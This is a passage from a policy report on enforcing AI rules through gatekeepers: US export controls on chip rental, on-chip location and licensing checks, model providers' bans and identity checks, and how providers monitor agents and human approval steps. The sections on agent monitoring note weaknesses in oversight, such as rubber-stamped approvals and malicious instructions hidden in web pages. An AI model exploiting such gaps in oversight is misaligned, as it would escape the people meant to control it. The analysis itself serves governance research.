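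In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud hosts verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. For a regulator, renting out computing power has an advantage over selling chips, because a host can end the service at any time, while a chip that has left the country is very hard to get back.

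In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud hosts and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to record details such as addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the proposal left out domestic customers, who could create the same risks. It would still have affected domestic customers, because a host can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone.

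The proposal had not become a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an earlier order from 2021.

KYC checks returned in January 2026 as a condition of selling certain chips to China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of export licenses that the government had previously presumed it would refuse. One condition was that the buyer screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The US government was thus relying on companies in China to check identities on its behalf, and it had few ways to find out whether they did.

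### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed most of the rental gap in November 2026. Its rule on *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, is the most ambitious use so far of data centers as gatekeepers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government issued the 132-page rule without advance notice or a chance to comment. According to the BIS press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside the bureau.

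#### Who needs a license

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export advanced AI chips if it knows that they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give certain foreign companies significant computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China, Iran or North Korea. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking who will use the data center.

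The rule measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100 chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes several provisions against obvious ways around the threshold:

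- Linked data centers count as one. These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. A host that rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies in Singapore and another 400 in Malaysia is below the threshold at each site but above it if the two are linked.
- A later change of use also needs a license. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and then begins to serve Chinese ones above the threshold, whoever now holds the chips has to apply, even if they had no part in the original sale.
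- Building the chips into foreign-made equipment doesn't help. Export rules normally exempt foreign goods that have only a small share of American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects the limits of American power. The United States can't easily shut down, say, a Malaysian company that rents computers to a Chinese one, but it can stop the company's next shipment of chips.

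#### Due diligence on ownership

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate whether companies in the listed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. This can be hard to establish. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, on Alibaba's behalf. Checking Speedmatrix's shareholders might not have revealed the connection, because one company can work for another without belonging to it. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a company in a listed country, so the host also needs to know whom its customer is working for. That information is in the customer's contracts, which the host doesn't normally see.

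A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. Chip factories and packagers also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a company in one of the restricted countries is not a data center chip. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face trade penalties.

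#### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement for data centers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

This exception depends on purpose, while the rest of the data center rule depends mainly on ownership and quantity. The same H100s can train a recommender system or a language model, and a Chinese video company that wants 5,000 chips can plausibly say they are for recommendations. Some recommender systems may have recognizable patterns of memory use and network traffic, but a host can't rely on these patterns to tell them apart from other AI work when the customer has a reason to disguise it. The host will probably have to accept the customer's word, write a promise into the contract or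 inspect the work more closely.

#### Early responses

By early December the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, so the evidence consists of announcements. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences. The company had spent about $7.6 billion on capital projects in the previous quarter, 60% more than a year earlier. It also makes its own AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive has called the most powerful in China. As such chips improve, the threat of losing American ones will matter less to the data centers that serve Chinese customers.

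Singapore's government consulted affected companies and said it did not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Malaysia went further in response to a separate US blacklist. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes official advice to data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven listed companies. Data centers can apply a list of seven names far more easily than a test of indirect ownership, although a listed company can set up a new firm under another name.

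At least one host has taken a much broader approach, similar to that of the banks that drop whole categories of customers. Bitdeer AI Cloud blocked internet traffic from every country in group D:5 and tightened KYC checks for all its customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). The company cited US export controls in general, not the November rule, and its block doesn't closely match that rule. A student in Shanghai who wants one chip for an afternoon is far below the rule's threshold but is blocked, while a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary connects from a permitted address, so only the KYC check can stop it.

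Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027. It also says that some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies are open to dispute.

### Controls on the chip itself

The measures described so far depend on companies checking their customers honestly. Some researchers would prefer to build some of the checks into the chips, mostly to verify where a chip is and whether it has permission to run.

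A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore in a millisecond or two. The same chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The operator can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so it can't make a distant chip seem close unless it extracts the key and uses it on another device near the server.

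A location check would help against smuggling but not against rental. The chips that Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba were in Johor, where they were supposed to be, so a location check would not have flagged them.

Licensing gives the chip's maker or a regulator more control. The chip tracks how much work it has done and slows down or stops when it reaches a limit, unless the operator installs a new license signed with the licensor's key. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the operator can bring the license in on a memory stick. If the operator breaks the rules, the licensor withholds the next license. Sastry and colleagues also discuss physical limits on how many chips can be connected, which would make it hard to build a machine for large training runs. Another option they discuss is requiring several parties to approve a risky run.

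#### Legal status

In May 2025, members of both chambers of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill required the Commerce Department to mandate location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment. It also required exporters to report credible signs that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional location-checking software for its customers.

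In the November 2026 rule, BIS relied on licenses and customer checks. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the rule requires a feature on the chip. Controls that can stop a chip from working are further from becoming law than location checks, and even their supporters mostly describe them as a subject for research.

#### The backdoor objection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the AI Action Plan, objected in April 2025 that on-chip controls would amount to a backdoor required by law. Encryption raised a similar concern in 1993, when the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let police decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher revealed a serious flaw in the chip. If every AI chip obeys a licensor's key, anyone who steals that key, or can force its owner to use it, could disable data centers that hospitals and power companies depend on.

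Nvidia has made the same argument about kill switches, and it has a commercial reason to. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but suspicion alone could lead foreign customers to look for another supplier.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, anticipated the objection, arguing that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring of users nor an insecure way into the hardware. The paper notes that advanced chips already include many of the necessary parts, such as firmware that accepts only signed updates. With an offline license, no one outside the data center can send the chip a command, and the license can specify only how long the chip may run. Other proposals would publish the design so that outsiders can look for flaws, or require several parties to sign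 each license so that one stolen key is not enough to issue one. Aarne, Fist and Withers accept that existing protections would need to be considerably stronger to withstand a determined state.

These replies work well for location checks. Checking how far away a chip is gives the checker no power over it, although any additional code can contain mistakes. The replies are less convincing for licensing, which is designed to let someone outside the data center stop the chip by withholding a signature. Careful design can reduce the number of people able to abuse that power but can't remove the power. A government also controls its own companies, so buyers abroad would have to trust that Washington would never order the licensor to let their licenses expire during a trade dispute.

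### Why this layer can hardly enforce the example rule

Cloud hosts are well placed to meet a duty to identify customers, as are chipmakers that sell directly to data centers. Both already know who pays them, though finding the real owner takes work. Hosts can also be required to report names and quantities, because their accounts already show, for example, that a customer used 10,000 chips for 50 days. A duty to monitor use is feasible if it is limited to amounts of computing power and broad types of work. Chipmakers could also be required to design chips that provide simple physical facts, such as their location, if lawmakers accept the security risks.

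The example rule depends on different facts. Suppose a job application is 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes) and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, reading the application takes about 10^15 operations, or a few seconds on one H100. All 52 million covered decisions in the hypothetical country described earlier would keep about four chips busy for a year. Even if each decision took a hundred times as much computation, they would need only about 400 chips, roughly half the threshold of the November 2026 rule.

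The cloud host could not see the retailer either. The host's customer is the model provider, so even the most thorough KYC check would identify a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, not the retailer or its headcount. If the host did learn that the retailer was ignoring the rule, it could enforce the rule itself only by cutting off the model provider, and therefore all of the provider's other customers.

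## What model providers can see and stop

A model provider is closer to the retailer's hiring decision than a cloud host is. It runs the model, so every prompt and answer passes through its computers in readable form. A cloud host can do little more than cut a customer off, while a model provider can refuse a single request, pass it to another model, warn the user or close the account. Model providers already do all of this to enforce their own usage policies, and a law that made them gatekeepers would probably rely on the same staff and software.

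### How a provider enforces its own rules

A provider can enforce some rules with account data alone. A customer usually gives an email address and a means of payment, and each request's IP address shows roughly where it came from. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, for instance, lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

Providers monitor what customers do with classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories such as harassment or self-harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also mentions blocklists and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. Some checks run before the customer gets an answer. In its services for security researchers, OpenAI may block or slow a request that looks like an attack, or reroute it to a fallback model.

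Users can report violations too, though this seems less dependable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which researchers reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers from an account in the name of a 13-year-old. Two weeks later, OpenAI had replied to one of the reports.

Staff then review some of what the software flags. In its report on 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, OpenAI said the violations that led it to terminate accounts typically came from manual review. A separate automated system tracked each account's history and sent warnings. Uploading child sexual abuse material could get an account terminated immediately, while lesser violations usually had to be repeated before termination.

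Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI promised in its report that a person would read each appeal, but users don't always believe this. In *Account Deactivated*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user posting as rvarella asked why the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. OpenAI's support team confirmed that the company had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told affected users to open a support ticket.

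### What the ban counts show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the fullest recent counts. From January to June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Reviewing each ban for five minutes would have taken around 1,000 full-time reviewers, so software probably made most of these decisions.

The total was nearly eight times the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned in the previous half-year. The company gives no reason for the rise. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or a few spammers may have kept replacing their banned accounts with new ones. Besides misuse, the total includes bans for breaching the terms of service and bans on accounts from unsupported regions. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 but said only that they were for violating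 its usage policy, so that figure may not be comparable.

About 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned appealed in the first half of 2026, and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans out of 36,000 appeals, or about 4%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal than a spammer with 10,000 accounts. But the published counts don't rule out a number far above the 42,000 bans reversed on appeal.

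Large platforms reverse a bigger share of their decisions than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, platforms covered by the Digital Services Act reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. But many of those decisions concerned single posts, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* gives government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no worldwide total of bans or appeals. The company's separate EU data can't supply those totals. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the data cover only activity in the EU, one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and the company counts warnings as suspensions of service.

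A regulator would also want to know how many violations the provider missed and how many private conversations its staff read to find the ones it caught. Neither company's ban figures include this information.

### Identity checks for sensitive capabilities

Providers increasingly check who a customer is before unlocking a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company may ask for verification when someone uses certain features of Claude, its AI model, or during routine checks. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. A business gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them, for example when reviewing an appeal.

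The strictest checks are in cybersecurity, where the same skill can repair a system or break into it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting security flaws for general release. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

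That program is now part of an OpenAI product called Daybreak, which has two levels of access as of late November 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on a company's own systems. Approved customers get "reduced refusals", meaning the model declines fewer security requests. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, only under Red. OpenAI decides each application partly on identity, intended use and risk, so paying isn't enough to get access.

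An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a physical security key and identity verification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification includes a government ID check and know-your-customer screening. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It may also deactivate an ordinary account if the user fails to complete a required identity check.

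An identity check suits this kind of risk because the main question is who should have the capability. The example rule, by contrast, lets every employer use AI for hiring and regulates only how they use it. An identity check would therefore establish little beyond an employer's headcount, which Anthropic doesn't ask businesses for.

The greater obstacle is that the model provider often sells to the application maker rather than the retailer, so it verifies only the application maker. OpenAI avoids this problem in Daybreak by forbidding customers to pass on their access. A general-purpose provider couldn't do that without giving up much of its business. It would have to ask application makers to verify their own customers, as the US government asked Chinese chip buyers to do in January 2026.

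### What a provider sees of an agent

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as searching files or sending emails, with limited supervision. It takes these actions through tool calls. The customer's software sends the model instructions, some data and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as "send this email to this address". The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step.

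The provider can see all the messages in this exchange, but it can't see what the software does between them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Anthropic's customers, the company's researchers (2026) found requests to make financial trades but couldn't tell whether any money had moved. They also couldn't reliably connect separate requests from a customer's software into one session. They had a fuller view of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the company makes the whole product and can follow a session from start to finish.

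In principle, agents could be easier to supervise than employees. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that a developer can build an agent to record everything it does, though in practice outsiders still see little. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to let them see more, mainly for agents that run on a provider's computers.

Agent identifiers would show other people and companies that they are dealing with an AI agent. An identifier could be a watermark in an image or a line of code attached to a request. It could also link to an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the user's goals and the company responsible. If a rejection email included an identifier, the applicant would know that an agent was involved and could complain. But an agent can send an email that a manager has carefully approved, so the identifier wouldn't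 show that anyone had broken the example rule.

Real-time monitoring would check an agent's actions as they happen and flag or block some of them. Chan and colleagues expect it to work best for clear rules, such as a ban on using certain tools. A provider could also pause a large transaction until the user confirmed it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. Monitoring doesn't require the provider to store anything, which matters to business customers with confidential data.

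Activity logs would record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires staff. Bias in its choices might become visible only after years and across many companies, so investigators would need detailed records that companies had kept for a long time.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments or providers could abuse the power to monitor AI agents. If agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about an agent becomes information about its user. The activity also runs through a few companies, which makes it easier to watch than the same activity by scattered individuals. Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount of data collected to depend on the risk of the activity, and they suggest giving investigators summaries or anonymized records unless they can justify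 seeing more. Another option is a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide who may see the data. The paper does not recommend that anyone adopt these measures now.

A provider enforcing the example rule would face such limits too. Some business customers already have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Investigators couldn't later examine a hiring decision made under such a contract unless the customer had kept its own records.

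### Three ways to reject 390 applicants

The example rule asks who made a decision, and the provider mostly has text and tool calls to go on. Suppose the retailer receives 400 applications for a job. Its recruitment software sends them to a model, which recommends ten people for interview and 390 for rejection. The retailer could handle the rejections in any of these ways:

- **The agent acts alone.** The software sends the rejections as soon as the model has answered.
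- **A manager approves unread.** The software shows the manager the recommendations, and the manager approves all 390 without opening a file. At one second each, this takes six and a half minutes.
- **A manager reviews.** The manager spends three minutes on each file, which takes 19.5 hours in total, and moves 12 people to the interview list.

Only the last complies with the rule. The evidence depends on who is looking and how the software works.

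| Who is looking | Agent acts alone | Manager approves unread | Manager reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, when the software handles approval and emails | 400 recommendations | 400 recommendations | 400 recommendations |
| Model provider, when the model receives the approvals and sends the emails | 390 rejections, no approvals | 390 approvals, then 390 rejections | 378 approvals and 12 changes, then 378 rejections |
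| Software maker, when its product records the manager's actions | No sign-off | 390 sign-offs, no files opened | 390 decisions, each after three minutes with a file |

When the software handles the approval and the emails itself, the provider can't tell the cases apart. Recruitment software could easily work this way, since it needs nothing more from the model once it has the recommendations.

The provider learns more if the model sends the emails, because the approvals then appear in the conversation. The provider could then spot an agent acting without approval, unless the retailer added a few lines of code that answer "approved" every time. The 12 changes suggest that someone read the files, but a lack of changes wouldn't prove that nobody did, since a careful manager might agree with all 390 recommendations. Timing doesn't show whether anyone read the files either, because a manager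 who reads printed applications all week and enters the results on Friday afternoon produces the same burst of approvals as one who read nothing.

Providers can also err in the other direction. A tool named "send rejection" may only queue a draft for a manager to read. Anthropic acknowledges in its study of agents that an agent that appears to act alone may have human review downstream that the company can't observe.

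The software maker has much better evidence because the manager works in its product. A manager could still open each file in the background while doing other work, but faking 19.5 hours of review takes more effort than clicking a button for six minutes, and it leaves more for an inspector to question.

### What providers have measured

Anthropic's agent study is the largest published attempt to measure delegation from a provider's side. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which customers' software uses to reach the model, and had Claude judge each call from its context. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

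The 73% is an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the data. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. One cause was that a transcript can include the words of someone who isn't steering the agent, as when an agent sorts customers' messages. A job application would create the same confusion. The study also counts tool calls rather than decisions, and nearly half of those calls came from software engineering, so it provides little evidence about hiring.

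New users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be sensible in programming, where someone can test the result before using it, but a manager who lets an agent send rejections can't stop one after the applicant has received it.

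A second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined consumers who let an AI make personal decisions. It covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, using software that prevented the researchers from reading individual transcripts. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The scale closest to delegation, "action distortion potential", measured whether users were handing over decisions that depended on their values. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the model's words unchanged.

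Severe cases on this scale made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The rate of moderate or severe cases across all three of the study's scales, including those for false beliefs and moral judgments, was around 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development. Such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in separate data from users who had rated Claude's answers, and users rated these conversations more favorably than average. A provider that simply gave customers what they liked might therefore encourage delegation.

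The model's ratings are approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that standard treats "moderate" as close enough to "severe". Because the category is so rare, even a small error rate could change the estimate a lot.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for people who had acted against their own values, and found signs of this in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They relied mostly on markers such as regret over a message the model had written. This method would have missed people who never came back to complain, so the true rate is probably higher. An employer who hands over hiring decisions may not regret it, and the study wouldn't count that as disempowerment if the results matched the employer's values, but the example rule would still forbid it.

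### What an approval step proves

A monitoring duty would require the provider to look for unreviewed decisions in this kind of data. The provider could prove what the customer asked for and what the model answered, so it could catch a retailer that instructed the agent to reject everyone below a certain score without consulting anyone. It couldn't prove whether a manager had reviewed the other cases, and a retailer could avoid detection by wording its instructions more carefully.

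A design duty could require a built-in approval step, which could prove that the software doesn't send a rejection without approval. The step would also record which account gave each approval and when. It wouldn't prove that anyone had read the file, and experience with coding agents shows that the gap between approving something and reading it can be large.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test whether users were careless, an outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate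 fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These results support Anthropic's decision to replace most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they might have been more careful with their employer's data. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of approving actions but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check protects against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

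Based on its research on agents, Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells agents, which are more useful with fewer interruptions. An automated check also couldn't satisfy the example rule, even if it made fewer mistakes than the manager, because the rule exists partly to keep people in charge.

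Better design could make approvals more meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but people also seem to pay more attention when they get fewer, larger questions. Recruitment software could ask the manager to give a reason for each rejection, or limit how many rejections a person can approve in an hour.

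It could also use the study's method. Suppose the software inserts five invented applicants over a year who clearly meet every requirement, each with a recommendation to reject. A manager who approves everything unread will miss all five, while one who reads the files and notices such an error 80% of the time has about a 0.03% chance of missing them all. The retailer could keep the results until an inspector asked for them, and nobody outside the company would need to read a real applicant's CV. Managers would have to accept that their software was testing them.

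A model provider can build an approval step into its own products, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. It has much less control over software that other companies build on its model. The provider could refuse to produce a "send rejection" call without proof of approval, but the application maker names the tools and could call this one "update record". For the example rule, the design duty belongs mainly with the application maker.

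### What European and Californian law require

The main laws on developers of advanced models regulate the models far more than the developers' customers. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to prepare technical documentation, give application makers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, identified mainly by their training compute, must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules since August 2026.

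California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so the harm from unreviewed hiring decisions falls far below its threshold.

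The duties to test a model and reduce its risks are closest to design duties, though both laws leave developers a lot of freedom to choose the measures. The requirement to report incidents is not a reporting duty in the sense used here, though a developer may have to mention a customer who was involved. Neither law makes developers verify customers' identities or read their conversations, but both give developers some reason to monitor, since they can't report incidents they don't notice. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes monitoring models after release.

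Another part of the AI Act is much closer to the example rule. It classes most AI systems for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The application maker has to design such a system so that it records events automatically and people can oversee it, override it and stay aware that they may trust it too much. The end user, such as an employer or lender, has to keep any logs under its own control for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the system. A person must be able to step in, but doesn't have to approve every decision. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

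## Exemptions for small users

The example rule exempts organizations with fewer than 50 staff, mainly because of cost. Much of the compliance work doesn't depend on a firm's size. If writing a review procedure and keeping the records costs $10,000 a year, that is $33 per employee for the retailer with 300 staff and $1,000 per employee for a bakery with ten. The exemption helps competition, since a fixed cost that is minor for a large firm can keep a small rival out of the market. It should also protect privacy, because an inspector has no reason to open the files of a firm that the rule doesn't cover.

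An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees will also lead some firms to put off hiring, because a firm takes on the whole compliance burden at once when it hires its fiftieth employee. In France, where many labor rules start at 50 employees, the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusual number of firms stay just below that size.

### Small actors, small activities and small suppliers

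An exemption based on an actor's size uses a measure such as headcount or revenue. Both are easy to check, but headcount is a bad measure for a limit on delegation, because a firm that hands its decisions to AI needs fewer people. An online lender with 12 employees could decide 200,000 loan applications a year and remain exempt. A company with 60 staff would become exempt from the example rule if it replaced 20 of them with software, even though this increases the delegation the rule was written to limit.

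An exemption can be based on the size of the activity, such as how many loans someone decides or how much computing power they use. The example rule could exempt an organization's first 500 covered decisions each year, though someone would have to count them. The rule would still apply to the online lender, but not to a builder with 60 staff who uses AI for a few purchase orders.

Legislators can also exempt small suppliers from gatekeeping duties. This is riskier than exempting small employers, because an exempt supplier makes evasion easier for all its customers, however large. If small software makers didn't have to build in a sign-off lock, a company of 20 people could sell recruitment software without one to hundreds of big retailers. This would cause displacement, the movement of restricted activity to suppliers or tools that the rule does not cover. Legislators could exempt only small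 suppliers whose customers are also small, but those suppliers would then have to find out how big their customers are.

### Current thresholds

| Rule | What counts | Threshold | Size of |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | 10^25 | Activity |
| California's SB 53 | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 | Activity |
| California's SB 53 | Developer's annual revenue, including affiliates | $500 million | Actor |
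| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Computing power a data center supplies to the restricted companies | 12 million TPP | Supplier |
| Example rule | Staff | 50 | Actor |

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk", which brings the Act's heaviest duties. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a safety plan only if it has both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and exceeded the law's revenue threshold.

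An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, times eight), so 758 of them reach the American threshold. Nvidia now sells its chips mostly in racks of 72. Based on its published speeds, a GB200 rack has about 2.9 million TPP, so the threshold is equivalent to a little over four racks. A newer Vera Rubin rack has about 10 million TPP at 8-bit precision, and a single rack would exceed the threshold using Nvidia's higher figure for 4-bit work.

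If 758 H100s ran all year at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 10^25 operations. A Chinese company that rented that many could reach the EU's training threshold in about a year and California's in about ten. Yet 758 H100s are a tiny share of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough to equip more than 2,600 data centers with the equivalent of 758 H100s each.

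In US export law, "de minimis" usually refers to the exemption for foreign goods with little American content. The November rule removes this exemption for data center chips. A test based on the American share of a product would be a weak control, because a manufacturer could lower that share by putting more foreign equipment around the same chips.

### How thresholds age

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better training methods reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. It places 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single method, to estimate how much capability extra computing power adds by itself. It attributes the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods.

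Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The two older Llama families imply a fourfold or fivefold rate, and the newest implies twentyfold, though Ho and colleagues trust that figure less. At sixfold, the compute needed for a capability now at California's threshold would fall to the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, in about 15 months, or in about nine months at twentyfold.

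Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have put some models on the wrong side of that threshold. Some of SB 53's duties attach only to individual models above 10^26, so they would not apply to most of this leading developer's releases for the year.

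backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. On that reading, what matters is how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need, which Kaplan's figure doesn't settle.

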